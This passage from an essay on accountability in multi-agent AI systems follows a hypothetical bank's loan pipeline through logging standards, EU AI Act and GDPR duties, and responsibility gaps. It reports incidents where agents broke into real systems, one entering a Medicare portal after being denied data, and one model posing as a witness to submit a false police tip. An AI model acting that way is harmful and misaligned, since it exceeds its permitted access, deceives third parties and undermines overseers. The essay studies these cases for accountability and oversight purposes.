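The records should include tool results, which are easy to overlook. If the reading agent calls a text-recognition program that wrongly returns "2,400", the agent has copied the figure correctly, and the error came from a program that may come from yet another company. The records should also include what each approver saw. If a member of staff saw only the summary and the vote on her screen, her approval doesn't show that anyone looked at the payslip.

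A version entry has to identify one fixed release. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name that points to the newest release, so after the next update, an entry reading "latest" no longer identifies the release that was used.

Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes a shorter list as a legal minimum. The log would record, at every handover between agents, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The regulator could then trace the £2,400 to the reading company, but she could not tell which version wrote the figure or whether a tool supplied it.

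Srinivasan mainly considers agents that choose other agents while they work. The deployer may not know which ones acted on its behalf. The bank chose its suppliers in advance and can find their names in its contracts. But if the reading agent could choose another company's agent to translate a foreign payslip, the bank might learn of that company only from a log.

### What the existing standards capture

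OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their operations. Each operation produces a "span", which records its start and end times and which operation called it. All the spans from one request share an identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models.

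The conventions recommend naming each model call after the operation and the model requested. The tests of hosted services showed that the requested model is not always the one that replies. A separate field names the model that answered, but it normally repeats what the provider reports.

A more serious gap for the bank is that recording the text of prompts and replies is optional. According to the database company Greptime (2026), programmers must switch it on. With the default settings, the bank could have a tree showing that the reading agent called a model at 10.04 and waited three seconds, but the tree would not contain the figure of £2,400. The default does help protect privacy, since the prompts contain people's payslips. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, considers the main fields for ordinary chat ready for everyday use but describes the conventions for agents and groups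 of agents as still evolving.

The bank can send its identifier with a request, and the reading company can attach it to its own spans. But the reading company normally keeps those spans in its own storage, under its own settings. Unless the contract gives the bank access to them, the bank's tree will show only that it called the reading agent and got a summary back.

A log must also identify each agent reliably. NIST, the American standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Earlier that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to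 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and next steps. The bank therefore can't yet ask its suppliers to comply with a finished NIST standard for agent identity.

NHI Mgmt Group, relying on a blog post by the software company WorkOS, says that delegation through several agents is the hard part. Suppose the bank lets the reading agent open an applicant's file. The reading agent passes the job to the translation agent, which asks the bank's document store for the payslip. A simple login check identifies only the translation agent. The store also needs proof that the request traces back to the bank's original permission and doesn't exceed it.

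Two protocols define the format of the messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a common format for AI applications to call tools and fetch data. Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, to pass tasks to one another. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and can name the company behind it, but the agent doesn't have to reveal its instructions, tools or memory to the agent that sends it a task. Under both protocols, each company decides how long to keep copies of the messages.

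| Means | What it can capture | What is missing when work goes to another company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | The order and timing of model calls, tool calls and agent steps, with their text if someone switches that on | Steps the other company logs only in its own storage |
| Identity standards | Which agent acted and with whose permission | What the agent read and wrote, and for now a settled way to follow permission through several agents |
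| MCP | The request to a tool and the result | How the tool's owner produced the result |
| A2A | The task, the messages and the finished work | The other agent's instructions and internal steps |

Srinivasan argues that without agent identity, no log can connect a harmful action to the developer responsible. That is true of agents that meet on an open network, but the bank already knows who built the reading agent. Its bigger problem is that it can't see what the agent did between receiving the scan and returning the summary. Signed messages like Audita's would show whether anyone had altered the record later, but would not add steps that a supplier never logged.

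### Why a full record may not allow a replay

Even with every item in the first table, an investigator who runs the file again may not get the same result. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Switching this off does not always make a hosted model repeatable, because the provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can change how the computer rounds its figures. If the reading agent misreads this payslip in 2 per cent of attempts, an investigator needs 149 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

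Reruns can also differ from the original in ways that matter for blame. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation. One model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted that model from points in the recorded run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the company concluded that the original ending may have been luck. Reruns are good evidence of what a model tends to do, but an outsider needs the original record to establish what it did in a particular case.

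A supplier may also have changed the service since then. Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's admission that a bug had worsened some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. The model's name did not change. A bank that used the model in August and reran the file in October would have been testing a repaired service. Suppliers also retire old models, so the bank could require them by contract to keep each version available for as long as an applicant can challenge a decision.

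Suppliers may refuse to show their agents' instructions because these are trade secrets. One compromise is to let an independent expert see them in confidence. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial term of eight weeks. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. That access depended on the company's consent, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic was unwilling to give members information they had requested about the incidents.

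The scanned payslip is the best evidence of the mistake, but it is also personal data, which data-protection law in Britain and the EU bars the bank from keeping for longer than it needs. The bank could delete the scan and keep a hash, a short code computed from the file. If the applicant later produced the same file, its hash would match, and the regulator would know that the bank had received that file. But nobody can rebuild a payslip from its hash, so replaying the decision would depend on the applicant having kept her copy.

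### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example, so the Act would probably cover the bank's system if it served customers in the EU.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article also lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring. A bank could therefore argue that it only needs to log times and scores, not the messages between its agents, though a regulator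 might reply that nobody could identify the risk of a misread payslip from such a log.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks covered by EU financial-services law keep these logs with the records that law already requires.

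The words "under their control" weaken the duty for a combined system. The bank would probably be both provider and deployer of the assembled system, since it put the parts together and uses the result in its own name, but it doesn't control the reading company's logs. An agent that only summarises documents may not be high-risk by itself, in which case its supplier might have no logging duty of its own. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring a written agreement in which component suppliers promise the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, subject to protection for trade secrets. The regulator's access to the reading agent's log could therefore depend on how well the bank negotiated that agreement.

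These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers have until 2 August 2028. The firm notes that the obligations have not changed.

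Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems placed on the EU market before the December 2027 date will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the bank launched its system in November 2027, it would have to decide whether each later change to the reading agent, a scoring model or the router substantially modified the whole system. Without a record of versions, the bank might not know that a supplier had changed a component.

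The Omnibus also affects who the outside inspector would be. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office alone now supervises systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are based on, and it can inspect them remotely and on site. The bank's system contains a language model from a separate company, so this rule would leave its supervision to national authorities.

### How long detection and reconstruction took in 2026

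In two documented incidents of 2026, AI agents acted on government websites without permission, and the companies that ran them took weeks to notice.

| Incident | Date | Company found it | Affected agency told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

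The OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the breach up to 54 days later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia 29 days after that, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

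OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the second delay by saying it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. The company accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

In the other incident, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model posed as a possible witness and submitted a false tip on the Philadelphia police department's page about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives.

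Anthropic could later quote both the tip and the instructions, so it had a usable record. Outsiders have less information because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request.

The published accounts each describe one agent, run by the company that had built it and held the record, so as far as they show, combining models did not cause either delay. Most of each delay passed before anyone looked, and in the Medicare case the company then waited four weeks to report what it had found.

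The cybersecurity incidents are closer to the bank's situation because they involved two companies. A partner had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The division of work contributed to the incidents, but it does not explain why Anthropic was slow to find them all. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. That set included an incident from January, which the company found only after it identified the missing set in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious. Every incident involved a single copy of Claude working alone.

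Anthropic took longer to work out why the models had acted than to establish what they had done. On 30 July, it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By 9 September, it had changed its mind. When it edited the record to make the signs that the targets were real clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

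Anthropic could run these searches and tests because it held the transcripts and the models. For a similar mistake in the loan system, each supplier would have to search its own logs, and none of the 2026 cases shows how long that would take. The January incident suggests that six months, the Act's minimum, is a short time to keep logs, because a supplier that kept them only that long might delete the evidence before anyone thought to look.

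## Can dividing the work leave nobody morally responsible?

Dividing the work rarely leaves nobody morally responsible, because somebody chose how to divide it and could usually have done so more carefully. But it can leave nobody to blame for a particular mistake, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Suppose an investigator with complete records finds that the reading agent left freelancers' incomes blank, that the scoring models treated the blanks as zero, and that every engineer followed a sensible convention and kept to the contract. Is anyone to blame for the refusals?

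Being morally responsible here means deserving blame or praise, which takes more than being one of the causes. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, set out three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. The person must be able to act on purpose and tell right from wrong, must have helped cause the outcome, and must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

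There are two well-known arguments that sometimes nobody meets all three conditions. One is based on the number of people involved, and the other on machines that nobody can predict. Either problem can arise alone. A government department can lose track of who decided something without using a computer, and a lone inventor can lose control of a single machine.

### Too many people to blame

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about government. Cooper and colleagues summarise four levels at which Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about its software. Different teams write different parts, often on top of other people's code. Finished systems depend on other systems that may be unreliable or fit together badly. Hardware can fail too, and it may be unclear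 whether the machine or the code was at fault.

The bank could face all four at once if a dirty scanner in a branch blurred the payslips. Nissenbaum added that the most visible cause of a harm is often far from where people made the decisions. The checking agent cleared the refusal, but a manager may have decided months earlier that the agent need not open the payslips.

For the freelancers, the argument from many hands would run as follows:

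1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they contributed to it through some fault of their own.
2. Many people contributed to the refusals, but each contribution was too small or too reasonable to deserve blame.
3. Only individual people can deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the refusals.

The words "too small" imply that a fixed amount of responsibility is divided among the people involved, so each person has less as more join in. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to this idea in 1985. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible as a lone killer would be. Philosophers disagree about a second case, in which it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought each assassin would still be fully responsible, while others say each would be less responsible because each shot only helped to cause the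 death. Neither side thinks the responsibility disappears. The freelancers' case resembles the second one, since the refusals required both companies' conventions. Shares that add up to one, such as Shapley values, therefore do not measure blame.

This reply works only if somebody was at fault. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, doubts that people in organisations are as blameless as they claim. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is a poor excuse, because it would also excuse every possible replacement. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the scoring company's engineers have a weak excuse. They may not have known how the reading agent handled freelancers, but missing figures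 are common in data from other companies, and they could have asked what a blank meant.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to find one person responsible for "the harm to freelancers" but easy to find out who failed to test the two components together.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit, because the damage an organisation does can far exceed the combined faults of its members. He argues that people who know an organisation's structure is dangerous, have the power to change it and do nothing may be responsible for the harm that follows. For the future, he would appoint overseers to monitor the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the monitoring is neglected. The overseers should be independent and well informed, but these aims conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.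 Thompson also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having many people involved.

At the bank, an overseer could check what each component assumes about the others. Appointing one would not settle who is to blame for refusals the bank has already sent, but the point about design applies to those too. Somebody connected two companies' products without testing how they handled irregular incomes. If that person should have known to test this, the second premise is false. Braham and van Hees (2009) likewise argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short.

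### When no company sees the whole chain

An overseer at the bank has no authority over its suppliers' engineers. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that discussions of accountability must consider such algorithmic supply chains, in which services from several companies together produce an outcome. They describe an "accountability horizon" that limits how far along the chain any one company can see.

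Cooper and colleagues describe a typical dispute in such chains. One company designs a model for general use, and another uses it for a specific purpose. If harm follows, the developer may have failed to state the model's limits, or the company using it may have failed to check that it suited that purpose. For example, the reading agent might run on a language model whose developer never tested it on blurred payslips and never said so. The developer and the reading company could then both be at fault, and one company's fault would not lessen the other's.

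Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether anyone is responsible from how hard it is to find out who is. They add that complexity makes it easy for companies to excuse themselves. The poor results in tracing failures through long runs are evidence only that it is hard to find out who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues are fairly optimistic about overcoming this difficulty, and call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

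But the two questions are connected, because a company that could not have known about a danger has an excuse. The bank would have a weaker excuse if it had bought the components without asking how they handled missing data.

Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, doubts that the whole network of companies, people and machines, which he calls an ecosystem, can be a subject of responsibility, because that requires awareness, rationality and the power to act. He would call an ecosystem responsible in a different sense if it establishes who is answerable for its effects. The bank could move towards this by naming, in its contracts, the company that must define what a blank field means. That would identify who has to answer next time, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone deserves blame for what has already happened.

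### Machines that nobody could predict

The second argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator is responsible while the machine works as the manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a defect.
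3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if its designers did everything right. Matthias thinks society cannot avoid such gaps in responsibility by giving up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

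The third premise only partly fits the loan system. If the suppliers release fixed versions, the components do not learn from the bank's applicants. Matthias would still say that nobody can inspect what a neural network has learned, and that designers lose some control to the machine's surroundings. In a combined system, each component's surroundings include the other components. The bank chose these components and can test them together, so it has more control over them than the owner of a lift has over the people who use it. The bank would have less control if its agents could choose other agents while they worked.

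Whether anyone is responsible depends largely on what people have to foresee. The reading company could not have predicted that its agent would misread this applicant's payslip, but it might know that the agent misreads one blurred digit in fifty. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistic cannot guarantee that no error will occur. On Thompson's standard, the figure matters a great deal, because a company that has it knows this kind of mistake is probable. Thompson's standard is closer to how people judge other risks. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will step into the road, but people don't accept that as an excuse. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly disclosing its dangers.

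But Matthias's conclusion may be correct if every company gave the right warnings, the bank tested the system and added a sensible check, and one misreading still got through. Baum and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the least biased hiring system anyone could build still treats a few applicants unfairly. Its developers and users may have done nothing wrong.

Matthias mentions accidents for which society already blames nobody. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Society bears the loss. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting somebody to be responsible when AI wrongs a person. The first is that people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care. The second is that the victim of a biased system, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, can reasonably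 want somebody to accept responsibility, because people built and used the system that harmed her. These are good reasons to ensure that somebody is responsible next time, but they do not make anyone blameworthy for a mistake that everyone took reasonable care to prevent.

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) rejects the concept of a responsibility gap as incoherent and a distraction, and favours studying "control gaps" instead. In a control gap, roughly, an agent has causal control over events without the moral control that should go with it. The reading agent fits this description. The figure it writes can decide whether an applicant gets a loan, but nobody can rely on the agent to consider what a mistake would do to the applicant. The useful question for the bank is then why it gave the agent so much influence without a check.

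### Can a group be responsible?

Christian List and Philip Pettit deny the third premise of the many-hands argument, which is that only individuals can deserve blame. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible: the agent faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of the options, and can choose accordingly. He argues that companies routinely meet these conditions, and that a company can be fully responsible even when its members have excuses.

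For example, the bank's complaints team may know that the system keeps refusing freelancers, while its purchasing team knows that the reading agent leaves some incomes blank. Employees on each team can say they didn't know what the other team knew. But the bank had both facts and could have set up a procedure to combine them.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) agrees that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members, and says that recognising group responsibility may avoid some responsibility gaps. The discursive dilemma lends some support to this view, because a group that keeps its judgements consistent must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject.

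If people can form a responsible group, perhaps a set of AI components can too. The table applies Pettit's conditions to the bank and to the linked components.

| Condition | The bank | The linked components |
|---|---|---|
| Faces significant choices | Decides whom to lend to and by what rules | Approve or refuse each file |
| Can recognise the value of the options | Staff and directors can debate whether a rule is fair | No component has the job of asking whether a refusal is fair |
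| Can choose accordingly | Can change the rules, the suppliers or a single decision | Cannot change the lending rules or their own connections |

The components fail the second and third conditions because of how the bank set them up. A language model could write a sensible paragraph about fairness to freelancers, but nothing in the system would act on it. A group of agents that reviewed its own lending rules and corrected unfair ones would come closer to meeting them. List (2021) tentatively accepts that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents, as companies do.

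Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that companies and AI agents are too different for one to be a model for the other. One difference is that a company contains people who can understand criticism and suffer the consequences. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, bases a company's responsibility on its being "conversable", roughly meaning that others can reason with it and hold it to its word. AI agents can also converse, but their accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, and the reading agent could not keep a promise to an applicant unless the bank let it.

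List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it functions as a moral agent or if somebody has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the moral agency requirement too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. He adds that an agreement could fill a responsibility gap only by relying on norms about group responsibility that are justified independently of AI. If so, signing such an agreement would not make the bank blameworthy unless those norms already did.

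Thompson accepts that organisations may deserve sanctions but objects to blaming only the organisation, because this treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of names would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the omission made the commission's report less useful to later decision-makers. A regulator who blames the bank should therefore also ask who connected the components without testing them.

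### Does a human decision-maker need the system's reasons?

Baum and colleagues recommend that a person often make the final decision, with advice from an AI system, so that somebody is directly responsible. They argue that this works only if the person has access to an explanation of the advice, preferably one that gives the system's reasons.

Their argument relies on the condition that a person is responsible for an action under a certain description only if they are in a position to know that the description applies. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, a personnel manager who follows a biased hiring system knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but may have no way to know that he is discriminating against her.

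The manager also has a problem when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he ranks an applicant among the best three and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation of the ranking, he cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. If the advice is useful only when he already agrees with it, there is little point in having it.

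The manager therefore needs to know which apparent facts the system relied on, how much weight each had, and whether one cancelled another. Knowing what change would have altered the advice may not be enough. For example, he might learn that the system would have recommended the applicant if her mother had not bribed a university to admit her. He still could not tell whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the credit for her degree.

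"Arbitrary" is too strong in some cases. A doctor can responsibly act on a reliable blood test without understanding its chemistry, and Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes settle a disagreement. Their argument is stronger in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

They consider only cases in which a person relies on one AI system and no other is involved. Suppose instead that the bank gives a loan officer the final say, and its three models vote two to one against an applicant she would approve. Model B doubts the documents, and model C finds the income too low. The system has no single set of reasons, but the officer does not need one. If she has each model's reasons and the voting rule, she can ring the employer and confirm that the documents are genuine. Model B's objection then fails, and without it the vote would have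 favoured the loan. A merged explanation that mentioned both income and documents would have hidden that one correction was enough to change the result. Checking each model's reasons works for three models but would be hopeless for a hundred, and the weights that different models give their reasons may not be comparable.

Errors can be harder for a human reviewer to catch when systems work in a chain. Baum and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations a decision-maker relied on, from normative reasons, which are facts that really count for or against a decision. The misread income of £2,400 was a motivating reason for the votes to refuse, but it was not a normative reason because it was false. An officer with the payslip would notice the discrepancy and correct it, but one who saw only the summary would accept the false figure, find the models' reasons convincing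 and refuse the loan.

The officer would not be in a position to know that she was refusing someone who qualified. By Baum and colleagues' condition, she would not be directly responsible for that mistake, even if she had a perfect explanation of the vote. In a chain, the reasons therefore need to come with their sources, so she can trace each figure to a document and check it.

Baum and colleagues also value a human decision-maker as an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. But someone who is easy to find may not deserve the blame. After an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, they say, the operator who was supposed to intervene was the most obvious candidate but not the only one. If the bank gave its loan officer two minutes per file and no access to payslips, it could blame her for every wrong refusal, but the fault would often lie with whoever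 designed her job.

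## What explanation is a person owed when several systems produced the decision?

The bank owes the refused applicant true reasons that she can understand and challenge, but not an account of what every component did. A regulator or court can demand much more. If she lives in Ireland, her main rights come from an EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A company that only handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor".

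Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

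Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask a controller whether it makes such decisions and, if it does, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Both rights are clearest when no human takes part in the decision. If the checking agent passes the file to a loan officer who properly reconsiders it, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply and that it need not explain the logic. Adding a human reviewer might therefore weaken the applicant's right to learn how the system reached the advice the reviewer followed.

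### When one company scores and another decides

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

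If that were right, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not decided anything and the lender generally did not have the information to explain it. The Court avoided this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the applicant can ask it directly about the logic behind the score. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender.

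The ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because lenders behave this way. A score that loan officers often overruled might not count as one.

SCHUFA was a controller that passed its score to another controller. If the bank's scoring company runs its models only on the bank's instructions, however, it is probably a processor, and the bank would owe the whole explanation itself, including the parts that only its suppliers understand.

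Now suppose that three independent companies, all controllers, each supplied one vote. If each company's model voted to refuse 100 applicants and at least one other model agreed on 70 of them, the bank would refuse only those 70. Each company could deny that its vote was decisive in almost all cases, although the three votes together settled every application. The judgment does not address this situation, but the Court interpreted Article 22 broadly to stop companies from avoiding it by dividing the work. The obvious way to apply that reasoning is to treat the combined vote as the decision and require whoever counts the votes, here the bank, to explain it.

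It is less clear whether the reading agent's summary could be a decision. A wrong income figure can determine the outcome of an application as surely as a low score can, but the summary does not evaluate the applicant as a score does. She may not need to show that the summary is a decision, because she has a simpler way to find the mistake.

### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

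An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

Legal opinion had long been divided on whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc recounts. The Court held that it does. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could use either. But a controller cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court suggested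 that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be true. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or require that CK be able to verify the explanation herself. In practice, a regulator or court has to check whether a simple explanation is accurate.

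The Court also pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) give people a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. For the loan applicant, this is more useful than an explanation of the logic. The £2,400 in the summary is personal data about her, even though an agent produced it. If the bank stored the summary, she can ask for it, notice the mistake and demand a correction.

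Even a true explanation can mislead her if it omits the recorded figure. Suppose the vote would have changed at a monthly income of £3,000. If the bank writes that it would have approved her with £600 more a month, she will add this to her real income of £3,400 and conclude that she needs £4,000. If it writes that it recorded £2,400 and would have approved her at £3,000, she will see at once that the recorded income is wrong.

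The Court gave trade secrets only limited protection. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

A bank cannot give an applicant instructions that its supplier never showed it. A regulator could request them directly from the reading company, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets regulators obtain information from processors as well as controllers. The applicant would normally have to ask the bank.

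### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that human review leaves in the GDPR. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the conditions. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and must not fall in the critical infrastructure category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

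The deployer must then explain both the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the bank's whole arrangement counts as one AI system, the bank could describe that system's role without mentioning the separate components. It would still have to give the main elements of the decision, and might need its suppliers' help to identify those elements.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers document how to interpret explanations of individual outputs, so that deployers can use this documentation when writing to the people affected. The bank is probably the provider of the assembled system, so it would have to write its own card from whatever the component suppliers told it.

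Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive therefore replaces it for credit scoring. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the directive entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The two rights overlap heavily, though the words "to the extent" may leave Article 86 some role in lending.

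Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this date, because it delayed only three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) gave the same date before the amendments.

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts systems already in use before December 2027 from everything in the Act except its bans, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption protects deployers as well as providers. Read literally, it prevents an applicant refused in late 2026 from relying on Article 86, even though that article formally applies. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the preamble justifies it mainly by providers' need for time. Until a court does so, the GDPR is the safer basis for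 the applicant's request for an explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person, a model or several models made the decision. The lender cannot just write that she failed to reach the pass mark, and by the same reasoning it could not just write that two of its three models voted against her.

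The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that gave "income" as a main reason could therefore be enough, though an applicant would learn less from it than from the recorded figure of £2,400. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

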